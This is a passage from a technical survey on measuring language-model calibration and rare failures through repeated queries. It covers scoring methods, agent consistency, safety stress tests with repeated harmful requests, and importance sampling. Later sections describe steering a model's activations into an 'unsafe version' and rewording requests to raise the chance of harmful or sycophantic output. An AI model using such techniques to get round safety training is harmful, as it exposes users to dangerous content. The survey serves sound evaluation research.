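Both scores are lowest at 70%, so a model that has to state its confidence before answering should say 70% whichever score is used. Yang and colleagues also prove that the two scores have different ideal confidences, but this result applies when the confidence can depend on the answer. A perfect judge of individual answers would then give 100% to the right ones and 0% to the wrong ones, while perfect capability calibration would still require 70% every time. Like the 70% result, the theorem assumes that the model states the same confidence whichever answer it gives. If its confidence is higher when it is right, the expected response score is lower than the theorem predicts.

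Researchers disagree about whether a model's confidence should depend on the answer it gives. Xia and colleagues simulated a model with evenly spread success rates and set its confidence on each question equal to its success rate. The Brier score was 0.17, which is what the variance of correctness alone would produce, so the capability score was zero. They consider this confidence uninformative because it is the same for right and wrong answers to a question. That seriously limits its use to someone deciding whether to trust one answer, but it is the right number for an evaluator who wants to know how often the model will fail on a question.

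Persistent failures show up more clearly in the capability score than in the response score. Suppose the model that always gets the same 5% of questions wrong and another with a 95% chance of success on every question both always state 95% confidence. Each has an expected response score of 0.0475, but the capability score is 0.0475 for the model with persistent failures and zero for the other.

For the made-up model from the first section, which is right only 5% of the time on 1% of questions, the fault raises the expected response score from 0.0475 to 0.0556 and the capability score from zero to 0.0081. The capability score is easier to interpret, but the sample still has to include an affected question for either score to show the fault.

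One answer also poorly predicts what will happen over several attempts. Yang and colleagues used whether one answer was correct to predict the chance of at least one success in k attempts. For Qwen3-8B on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the mean squared error rose from 0.05 for one attempt to 0.15 for 64 attempts. If the single answer to the 70% question is wrong, for example, this method predicts that the model will never succeed, although the model is almost certain to succeed at least once in 64 attempts.

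### How few repeats distort the score

An evaluator can't observe the true success rate, and has to estimate it from R answers. The observed rate has a variance of μ(1 − μ) ÷ R, and this is added to the squared error:

expected measured squared error = (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ) ÷ R

For the question with a 70% success rate, ten repeats add 0.21 ÷ 10 = 0.021, even if the model states exactly 70%.

| Repeats | Standard error of the observed rate (points) | Amount added to the squared error | Measured score at 70% confidence | Measured score at 95% confidence |
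|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 | 0.2725 |
| 5 | 20.5 | 0.0420 | 0.0420 | 0.1045 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 | 0.0835 |
| 20 | 10.2 | 0.0105 | 0.0105 | 0.0730 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 | 0.0646 |

The true scores are 0 and 0.0625. With one repeat, the measured score is the response score. As with the average gaps in the previous section, asking more questions doesn't reduce this bias.

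Yang and colleagues give a correction, which subtracts an estimate of the added amount:

corrected squared error = (s − observed rate)² − observed rate × (1 − observed rate) ÷ (R − 1)

Suppose a model states 70% confidence, its true accuracy is 70%, and it answers correctly in nine of ten repeats. The uncorrected error is 0.2² = 0.04, and the correction subtracts 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 9 = 0.01, which leaves 0.03. With seven correct answers, the uncorrected error is zero and the corrected error is −0.023. Over all possible results, the corrected values average zero, which is the true error. A single corrected value can still be far off, so the correction is useful mainly for averages over many questions. It also needs at least two repeats, because one answer doesn't show how much the outcome varies.

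The correction matters when an evaluator compares different models. With ten repeats, random variation adds 0.025 to the score of a model that succeeds half the time on every question, but adds nothing to the score of a model that either always succeeds or always fails on each question. Without the correction, the second model could look better calibrated simply because its results are more consistent. When an evaluator compares several ways of obtaining confidence from one model, using the same questions and answers, the correction subtracts the same amount from every score, so the ranking stays the same.

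### How many repeats make an average stable

Yang and colleagues used 100 answers per question in their main experiments. To check whether this was enough, they collected 200 answers per question as a reference. They drew samples of 10, 20 and so on up to 190 of these answers, 1,000 times for each size, and recalculated the Brier scores and the ranking of the methods. For most combinations of model and question set, both were stable at 100 answers, and often at fewer.

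The test may make the scores look slightly more stable than they are, because the smaller samples came from the same 200 answers. If the researchers drew them without replacement, a sample of 100 contains half of the reference set, and its success rates would differ from the reference rates by only about 70% as much as those of a separate set of 100 answers would differ from the true rates. The conclusion about averages is still plausible, since the bias at 100 repeats is at most 0.0025.

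Byun and colleagues used repeats for a different purpose, taking agreement among 20 answers as the model's confidence. They write that this approach needs at least ten answers for a reliable estimate. Their models were overconfident by 19 to 34 points on average. With ten answers, the share that agree has a standard error of up to 16 points on a single question, but much of this error cancels out in an average over many questions, so ten answers are probably enough to detect overconfidence that large.

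Using more answers doesn't always improve this kind of confidence. Yang and colleagues measured the capability score for this confidence with 5, 10 and 20 answers. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's score improved from 0.161 to 0.130 and then 0.114. This is partly because agreement among five answers can't be lower than 20%, even if they are all different, and this model was right only 2% of the time. With 20 answers, the minimum is 5%. But gpt-oss-20b's score on TriviaQA worsened from 0.127 to 0.141. When a model's most common answer is wrong, collecting more answers only reinforces its confidence in that answer.

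Both recommendations concern averages and don't guarantee an accurate result for any one question. Even with 100 repeats, the observed success rate on the 70% question has a margin of error of about 9 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 320 repeats.

Rarer failures are even harder to detect. If a model fails on a question 3% of the time, all 100 repeats will be correct about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰). The observed success rate is then 100%, and a stated confidence of 99.9% looks almost perfectly calibrated. With 20 repeats, the evaluator misses the failure 54% of the time, and with ten, 74% of the time. The average score would hardly change in any of these cases. At 99.9% confidence, a 3% failure rate gives a squared error of 0.029², or 0.0008, which adds less than one millionth to the capability score in a test of 1,000 questions.

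If three of the 100 repeats fail, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0.6% to 8.5%, so a stated confidence of 99% could be almost accurate or far too high.

### Agents over repeated runs

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency and calibration in agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The researchers set the temperature to zero for models that allowed it, and asked the agents to rate their confidence after finishing.

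They measured consistency of outcomes with

consistency = average of (2 × observed success rate − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, 0.36 if four runs have the same result, and 0.04 if three do. Consistency was modest for all the models, including recent ones. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it in every run.

Using only five runs also makes agents look more consistent than they are, for the same reason that few repeats distort the capability score. With unlimited runs, a task with a 70% success rate would score 0.16, but with five runs it scores 0.33 on average. Even a task with a 50% success rate averages 0.20 instead of zero. True consistency is therefore probably lower than reported.

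Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task, which makes their results vary more. Another possible reason is that smaller models fail some tasks every time, which counts as perfect consistency.

Calibration, measured with ECE, improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well. The researchers also measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench. On GAIA it did not improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the newest models. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a summary by the same Princeton team, has the heading "Calibration Improves, but Discrimination Stagnates", which leaves out the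 improvement on τ-bench.

A model's calibration can improve even if its confidence gets no better at distinguishing successes from failures. Suppose an agent always reports 90% confidence. If its success rate rises from 60% to 85%, its ECE falls from 30 points to 5, but its confidence is still the same whether it succeeds or fails. This could explain some of the improvement in the Princeton data, since accuracy rose over the same period. Discrimination matters more than a low ECE for catching rare overconfident failures.

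The τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks, which makes discrimination hard to measure precisely. If an agent fails about five of them and tends to fail the same ones in every run, a discrimination of 0.7 has a standard error of more than 0.1, so small differences between two models could easily be due to chance.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide the catastrophes of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time. Their calibration score is still an average, so it could hide rare miscalibration in the same way.

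The study used only 26 of the original 50 τ-bench tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Most agents looked better calibrated on these 26 tasks than on the original set. An agent that solves a task and is confident about it appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

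## What experiments with repeated queries have found

Most published experiments with repeated queries measure how often a model fails but not how confident it was. They still show whether failures are spread over many questions or concentrated on a few, and how much additional repeats reveal.

### Easy questions, six answers each

Humanity's First Exam (HFE) is a set of questions that most people find easy but leading models sometimes get wrong. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues built it at Google and tested 18 models on it (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. HFE has 136 families of four closely related prompts, 544 in all, and the researchers collected six answers to each prompt.

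The main measure is pass^k, the probability that a model answers all of k queries on the same question correctly. It is much stricter than the more common pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. A model that is right 90% of the time on a question has a pass@4 of 99.99% but a pass^4 of 66%.

Kelly and colleagues also calculate both measures for whole families, so a model has to succeed consistently on the variants as well as on repeats. The five best models answered correctly 96 to 98% of the time. Their family pass@4 was 100%, which means they answered correctly at least once in every family, but their family pass^4 ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the two family scores differed by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

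For the best models, most of this drop would be expected even if failures were independent. If each answer has a 96 to 98% chance of being correct, four independent answers are all correct 85 to 92% of the time. The family score is therefore weak evidence of whether failures are occasional or persistent. Suppose one model fails 3% of the time on every prompt, and another always fails on 3% of prompts and never on the rest. On single prompts, pass^4 is 89% for the first model and 97% for the second. But if the second model's failures all lie in different families of four variants, they affect 12% of the families, and its family score is 88%, almost the same as the first model's 89%.

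Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. GPT-5.2's failure on the drawing of the boat and the drone, described in the first section, fits this pattern.

To estimate pass^4 from six answers, an evaluator takes all 15 possible groups of four and calculates the share with no errors. If one answer is wrong, only the 5 groups without it have no errors, so the estimate is 5 ÷ 15, or one third. The table shows the results for a prompt with a true failure probability of 5%.

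| Wrong answers out of six | Probability | Estimated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 23.2% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 6.7% |
| 3 or more | 0.2% | 0% |

The true pass^4 is 0.95⁴, or 81%, and the estimates average exactly that, so the method is sound for an average over hundreds of prompts. The estimate for any one prompt is very coarse, because it is either 100% or at most 33%. All six queries succeed 74% of the time when the failure rate is 5%, and 94% of the time when it is 1%, so a perfect score is weak evidence that the model is reliable on that prompt.

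HFE's failure rates also don't apply to easy questions in general, because the researchers gave each candidate question to five models four times and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. A question that one of the models always fails would certainly pass this filter, but a question that all five models fail 1% of the time would pass only 18% of the time. The filter therefore removes most questions that models fail this rarely.

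The selection of questions also becomes outdated quickly. The researchers chose the questions in May and June 2026, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models improved significantly in the six months before the November launch. The company is asking the public for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, which will keep the test difficult but make scores from different versions harder to compare.

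### Harmful requests repeated up to 100 times

Engineers expose electronics to heat and vibration so that faults appear sooner than in normal use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applies this idea to language models. Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST) sends a model the same request many times, sometimes at a higher temperature, and another model judges each response.

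Broadwater took about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a collection of safety tests, and gave them to GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Each model received every prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Under this repeated testing, called APST, every model had fewer prompts with no failures than under a conventional test, which used three responses per prompt at temperature zero.

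The results depend heavily on what counts as a failure. These are the failure rates at temperature zero for two of the models, each based on 9,000 responses.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful content or failure to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Any of these or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Gemma's failure rate is 11 times that of gpt-oss-20b under the second definition but only 2.5 times under the third, because gpt-oss-20b produced incoherent text in 6% of its responses. An evaluator who changed the definition between two versions of a model could easily mistake the effect of the new definition for a change in the model.

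Broadwater multiplies these rates by the number of queries to predict how many incidents a deployed model would cause. At 1.3%, 100,000 queries would produce about 1,260 harmful responses. But this estimate holds only if all the queries resemble the test prompts, and most users don't send harmful requests.

A second paper on the same four models, Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), found that failures were concentrated in a minority of the combinations of prompt and model. The average failure rate was 14.4% in the conventional test, which takes three responses per prompt, and some prompts failed all three times. If every prompt had failed at the average rate, 63% of the combinations would have had no failures, but 82% had none. One model failed far more often than the others, which explains only a little of the difference.

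In this paper, Broadwater concludes that tests with few samples systematically underestimate the risk. That is true of the number of prompts on which a model can fail, but not of the average failure rate. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time on each of 100 prompts:

| Repeats per prompt | Average observed failure rate | Prompts with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5 |
| 3 | 5% | 14 |
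| 20 | 5% | 64 |
| 100 | 5% | 99 |

Querying each prompt once gives the right average, with more random variation, but it can't identify the other 95 prompts on which the model sometimes fails.

Both papers report that estimated failure rates stabilize after about 20 to 50 repeats per prompt, and Broadwater suggests stopping once they do. This rule is reasonable for measuring an average, but it would be poor for detecting rare failures. If a model fails on a prompt 1% of the time, there is a 61% chance that 50 repeats will show no failures, and the estimate would then look stable at zero.

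The evidence on temperature is less clear. Both papers include a preliminary test in which Gemma's failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature zero to 7.6% at 1.0. In the main comparison, however, the first paper reports little change for three models and a fall from about 8% to 3% for gpt-oss-20b, while the second reports that higher temperatures increased failures. The papers also give different numbers of prompts, about 90 in one and about 225 in the other, although both describe the same models and the same schedule of repeats. These results are a poor basis for choosing a test temperature.

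### Refusals across seeds and temperatures

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), a study of refusals, comes closer to addressing how many repeats a safety test needs. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to every request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

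Larsen found that between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label, depending on the model. Some of these requests switched only between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests with more than one label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

The changes were also concentrated on particular subjects. Larsen classified a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By this definition, 89% of the 112 requests involving copyright were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. Plausibly, the models had clear training on self-harm but no clear standard for whether reproducing a copyrighted text was harmful. If so, repeating the copyright requests would mostly measure the effects of an unclear policy.

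Larsen then tested how well a few responses from Llama 3.1 8B predict the majority label of all 20. One response agreed with the majority 92.5% of the time. At a temperature of zero, one response agreed with the majority of five seeds 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% at 1.0. Larsen recommends at least three responses per request for general testing and ten or more for decisions about deployment.

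These recommendations don't work for rare failures, because the majority label discards them. If a model refuses a request 19 times and complies once, the majority label is "refusal". A test that sampled only the compliant response would be marked wrong, even though it had detected the dangerous behaviour. The second column below gives Larsen's results over all requests, and the third gives the chance that the sample includes the one compliance.

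| Responses drawn from the 20 | Agreement with the majority | Chance of including a single compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 15% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 25% |
| 10 | 97.8% | 50% |

A sample of three or more responses always gives the correct majority label for this request, so the test looks perfectly reliable even though it usually misses the compliance. Evaluators looking for rare failures should record every harmful response and report how often such responses occur.

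Larsen does this in one part of the study, which covers the 454 combinations of request and model with at least one full compliance. The median number of attempts needed to get compliance was two. This median describes requests that succeed often, because a request that succeeds 1% of the time has only an 18% chance of being included after 20 runs.

When an evaluation records single failures, its results depend more on the judge's accuracy. Larsen found prompts for which a model had given identical responses across all five seeds at temperature zero, and checked whether the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave those responses the same label. The judge gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama, but on 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. It was running with random sampling, which probably contributed. The variation in those nine cases came entirely from the judge, but an evaluator who looked only at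 the labels would have attributed it to the model.

The choice of judge also changes the results. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B agreed on 89% of the responses that both labelled. In 940 cases, the Llama judge recorded a refusal where the Claude judge recorded full compliance, while the reverse happened only six times. When Larsen kept only the responses on which they agreed, the share of requests with changing labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. A person should therefore read any response that is the only evidence of a rare failure.

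### Failures without a stated confidence

HFE, APST and Larsen's study count failures without comparing them with stated confidence, so they don't measure calibration. Two models can have the same pass^4 even if one states 95% confidence and the other 99.9%.

For questions with a right answer, an evaluator could easily add the missing step by asking for a confidence with each of the six responses. For harmful requests, the evaluator would first have to decide what the confidence refers to. It could be the model's probability that its response is acceptable under a given policy, but a model that misunderstands the policy would then look overconfident for a different reason than a model that gets a fact wrong.

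### High confidence in broken code

*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) compares failures with confidence in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It tests them on three sets of programming tasks, where running the program shows whether it works. It takes confidence from the models' token probabilities rather than asking them for a number.

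One example task is to check whether any two numbers in a list are close together. A program that compares every pair passes, but one that compares only neighbouring numbers fails, because two close numbers may be far apart in the list. CodeLlama's average token confidence was similar for both programs. Each line of the wrong program is ordinary code, so every token can be likely even though the method is wrong.

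Rathnasuriya and Yang compared 17 uncertainty measures calculated from generated programs. Some of the measures used up to ten samples per task. They scored each measure on discrimination, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best measure for each model and task set scored between 0.60 and 0.70, and no measure was consistently best. Keeping only the programs with the lowest uncertainty didn't reliably improve accuracy, and sometimes reduced it.

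Adjusting the confidence scores afterward brought them much closer to the average success rate, but the adjusted scores predicted individual results little better than that rate alone. Better calibration did not mean better discrimination for the agents on GAIA either.

The researchers also sampled up to 50 programs per task. The first few extra samples solved many more tasks, but the gains then shrank, and some tasks remained unsolved. If all 50 programs fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 5.8%, so the model fails that task on every or nearly every attempt. These results depend on a test suite, without which a user would have 50 plausible programs and little indication that none of them worked.

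This evidence has limits for studying rare miscalibration. Failures were common, with the models passing between 6.5% and 78% of tasks depending on the set. Average token confidence also isn't the probability that a program is correct. If each of a program's 100 tokens has a probability of 95%, the whole program has a probability of only 0.6%, and neither figure estimates its chance of passing its tests. The study found that wrong code often has high token confidence, but it doesn't show how often a model that states 99% confidence would be wrong.

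### When every repeat is wrong

An evaluator who knows the correct answer can detect a persistent failure, like GPT-5.2's on the boat question, in a single run. If nobody knows the answer, the failure may go undetected even after 1,000 runs.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gives the same answer each time a question is repeated, and gets 960 right. Any one of its answers then has a 4% chance of being wrong. That chance is still 4% after 20 repeats, because the model repeats its answer whether the answer is right or wrong.

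If a model is usually right but sometimes wrong, its answers to repeated queries will disagree, which is a warning even without an answer key. Repeats can therefore help a deployed system catch occasional errors, but catching a persistent error requires evidence from outside the model, such as a test suite, a reference book or an expert.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these failures self-consistent errors. They found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or more. All four types of error detection they tested were much worse at catching self-consistent errors than inconsistent ones. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors may therefore be ones that repeating a query can't reveal.

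### Asking a different model

Tan and colleagues also noticed that different models often make different self-consistent errors, which suggests using one model to check another. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does this using only the models' text. It measures how similar in meaning a model's repeated answers are to one another and to answers from a small group of other models. If the model agrees with itself much more than with the others, the method raises its uncertainty estimate.

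The combined measure is the sum of the two measurements, so it can be high because the model contradicts itself or because other models contradict it. In tests on ten tasks with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, it identified wrong answers better than self-agreement alone. The improvement came from cases in which a model consistently gave the same wrong answer.

A made-up example shows what such a check can and can't do. The model above always gives the same answers and gets 40 of 1,000 questions wrong. A second model gives the same wrong answer on 10 of those 40 and a different answer on the other 30. It also makes 60 mistakes on questions the first model gets right.

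| | First model right | First model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Models agree | 900 | 10 |
| Models disagree | 60 | 30 |

If a person checks only the questions on which the two models disagree, they check 90 questions instead of 1,000 and find 30 of the 40 errors. The error rate among the other 910 answers is 1.1%, compared with 4% overall. The 10 errors that remain are harder to find because both models gave the same wrong answer.

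Comparing answers between models works better when their mistakes are more independent. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about separately written programs, which tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Language models often learn from much of the same text, so a widespread misconception could affect all of them. Agreement between models is stronger evidence than agreement between repeats, but it doesn't replace an answer key when an evaluation has to establish a very low error rate.

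### Are the failures random or systematic?

Researchers disagree about which kind of failure will dominate as models become more capable. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hägele, Gema and colleagues argue that random failures deserve more attention. They gave models the same tasks repeatedly and divided the error into bias, which stays the same across runs, and variance, which changes from run to run. They call variance's share of the error "incoherence".

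If each answer is simply right or wrong, and a question has failure probability p, its error can be divided as

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the systematic part of the error and the second is the random part, so the random share is 1 − p. This share is 95% for a question that a model fails 5% of the time, but only 5% for one that it fails 95% of the time. Incoherence therefore falls as failures become more frequent.

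Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but no more coherent, and sometimes less, on hard ones. The researchers expect future AI failures on long, difficult tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a critique published on the forum LessWrong, argues that larger models were more coherent in most of the experiments and that the paper's summary overemphasizes the exceptions. The paper's measure of incoherence can also mislead, because it is the ratio of random error to total error. If a larger model reduces the systematic part of its error from 0.10 to 0.02 and the random part from 0.10 to 0.04, its incoherence rises from 50% to 67% even though both parts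 fell substantially.

An average can also hide a rare persistent failure, as it does with ECE. The most serious fault of the hypothetical model that states 95% confidence is the 1% of questions that it gets wrong 95% of the time. But its average error is 0.059, of which 0.0475 is random, so its incoherence is about 80%, which suggests that it mostly makes chance mistakes.

Task difficulty explains much of the apparent conflict between the studies. Tan and colleagues looked at short questions, where larger models lose most of their random errors and keep the consistent ones. Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models were more coherent on easy tasks. Their evidence for random failures comes mainly from long or difficult tasks, where a model makes many decisions and a small difference in any of them can change the outcome. The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested fit this pattern,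 since they often failed to repeat a success.

But difficulty is only part of the explanation. Zhou and colleagues' programming problems were far from trivial, yet most gave the same result in all five runs, although the low temperature may have contributed. Kim and colleagues also found that errors on school maths problems were concentrated on particular inputs.

On short factual questions, a strong model's remaining errors are likely to recur, so an evaluator will find more of them by asking new questions than by repeating old ones. On long agent tasks, a single success is weak evidence of reliability, and repeating the task may reveal failures that did not occur in the first run.

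## Estimating failures too rare to sample directly

Direct sampling stops being useful when a failure is so rare that the observed rate is almost always zero, however many queries an evaluator can realistically run. The evaluator then can't tell a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Wu and Hilton (2024) describe this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* and study a narrow case in which the prompts vary at random, the model always picks its most likely next token, and the failure is one particular token. Later methods cover whole answers, and most of them use importance sampling.

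### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the evaluator deliberately draws more inputs from where failures are likely, then gives each result a weight that corrects for this. If P(x) is the probability of input x in normal use and Q(x) is its probability in the test, then

failure rate ≈ average of (1 if the model fails on x, otherwise 0) × P(x) ÷ Q(x)

Suppose a maths question contains one of 100 equally common fractions. A model fails 4% of the time when the fraction is 3/11, 6% of the time when it is 5/13, and never for the other 98. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.06, or 0.1%. An evaluator who draws 1,000 questions at random will see one failure on average, and none 37% of the time. The table shows what happens if the evaluator instead uses each of the two difficult fractions in 40% of the draws.

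| Fraction | Share in normal use | Share in the test | Weight | Expected failures in 1,000 draws | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/11 | 1% | 40% | 0.025 | 16 | 0.4 |
| 5/13 | 1% | 40% | 0.025 | 24 | 0.6 |
| Others | 98% | 20% | 4.9 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted failures add up to 1.0 in 1,000 draws, which gives the correct rate of 0.1%. The standard error is 0.015 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for random sampling, which would need about 42 times as many questions to be as precise.

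The method is right on average only if the test can draw every input on which the model might fail. Suppose the evaluator knows about 3/11 but not 5/13, so 80% of the draws use 3/11 and none use 5/13. The estimate then averages 0.04%, and a typical 95% interval from 1,000 draws runs from 0.026% to 0.054%, which excludes the true rate. More draws would narrow the interval around 0.04% without correcting the error.

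Giving 5/13 a tiny probability corrects the average result but not the typical one. If 5/13 comes up once in 10,000 draws, each failure on it has a weight of 100. A test of 1,000 draws has a 0.6% chance of including such a failure. About 994 tests in 1,000 would give a rate near 0.04%, and the other six would give about 10%. These rates average 0.1%, but no single test would give a rate close to that.

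A common safeguard, called defensive sampling, is to draw a fixed share of the inputs as they occur in normal use. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10, so a single failure can't distort the estimate as badly. But a test of 1,000 draws would still have only a 6% chance of including a failure on 5/13.

### Learning where a model fails

Evaluators don't usually know in advance which inputs are difficult. Kim and colleagues, whose failure rates for two models appeared earlier, use the cross-entropy method to find them. They took nine templates based on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and made about 100,000 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. The model answers each variant several times, and it fails if the most common answer is wrong or if there is a tie. The method then works as follows:

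1. Make every value of every name and number equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of 500 to 100,000 variants and find the ones on which the model fails. If there are none, draw another batch with the same probabilities.
3. Weight each failure by P ÷ Q, so that a value doesn't look difficult just because the test has drawn it often.
4. For each name or number in the template, calculate the weighted share of failures that have each possible value.
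5. Move the probability of each value a tenth of the way toward that share, and go back to step 2.
6. After ten rounds, mix in 10%, 30% or 50% of uniform sampling as a safeguard, and estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

For example, if a value starts with a probability of 1% and accounts for 82% of failures, its probability rises to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 82%, or 9.1%, after one round and to about 54% after ten. The small steps keep a few early failures from having too much influence.

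Kim and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In three cases, a single value accounted for most of the failures.

| Model | Value | Share of failures | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 1 cup of water in a ratio of sugar to water | 86% | Converted cups to teaspoons without a reason |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2/7 of the balls are blue | 82% | Calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24 |
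| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | An area of 35 | 81% | Multiplied 35 by 43 incorrectly |

When failures are this concentrated, the method can greatly reduce the computation needed. The largest reduction was 156-fold, for Gemini on the template with the area of 35, using the most common of 16 answers. With eight answers the reduction was less than threefold, and with four there was almost none. Taking the most common of many answers removes occasional errors, and the persistent errors that remain are more concentrated. No other combination of model and template had a reduction above about 17-fold. On another template, where Gemini failed 2.59% of the time and its failures were more spread out, the method saved almost nothing.

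On a template about fish, the failure rates were 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.0328% for Gemini and 0.0614% for Qwen. All three models would look nearly perfect on a typical test, but the relative standard errors are only about 1 to 3%, so the difference between gpt-oss-20b and Gemini is real for this template. Even the lowest rate is 25 times the one in 100,000 that "five nines" (99.999% accuracy) would allow.

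The method also needs some failures to start from. At a failure rate of 0.0254%, a first batch of 1,000 variants has a 78% chance of containing none, and a batch of 10,000 has an 8% chance. Kim and colleagues excluded combinations of model and template with too few failures for a reliable estimate. Where they saw no failures in a million draws, they could give only the ordinary upper bound, 0.00053%. Importance sampling therefore didn't help where the model was most reliable.

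Another weakness is that the method adjusts each part of the template separately. Suppose a model fails on 35 × 43 and 12 × 89 but not on other products. Making all four numbers more likely would also produce many questions that don't cause failures, such as 35 × 89.

To save computation, Kim and colleagues stored 16 answers per variant for Qwen, 32 for Gemini and 40 for gpt-oss-20b, and repeatedly resampled from these instead of generating new answers. This can distort the estimated rate. Suppose Qwen gives the same wrong answer to a variant 20% of the time. That answer would win or tie about 0.7% of the time with 16 new answers, but about 4% of the time on average with 16 answers resampled from a stored set of 16, because some stored sets contain unusually many wrong answers. The researchers checked their confidence intervals with the same stored answers, so the check could not have revealed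 this problem.

### Making a rare response more likely

Kim and colleagues changed the inputs. If the prompt is fixed, failures come from random sampling of the model's outputs, so the evaluator has to change the model instead. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first gave five models 313 harmful requests 10,000 times each, without trying to get around the models' safety training, and used a judge model to label the responses.

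| Model | Requests with a harmful response when the model always picks its most likely token | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes could account for some of this increase. If the judge flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to 63% of requests even if every response were harmless. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's responses.

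To avoid generating so many responses, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model. They record the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and calculate the average difference between the two. Adding this difference to the model's activity as it generates text makes harmful responses more likely. They then sample from the unsafe version and weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

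These weights can become extreme because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the unsafe version makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times as likely. The researchers therefore keep the two models close by blending their token probabilities and returning to the original model after the first part of the response. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the settings, then apply the same unsafe version to all the requests.

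The estimates generally agreed with direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses. Angell and colleagues report that 500 responses are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. But a direct sample of 10,000 responses would contain only one such failure on average, so it is a poor standard of comparison at that level. The researchers also left out requests with no harmful responses in the direct sample. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the estimates are accurate for much rarer failures, although the paper includes estimates as low as 5 × 10⁻¹².

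The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). The researchers tested two models on 20 leading questions for each. Importance sampling helped more with sycophancy, which was rarer.

An accurate estimate for one prompt may not apply to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful response rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording.

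### When the altered model misses a failure

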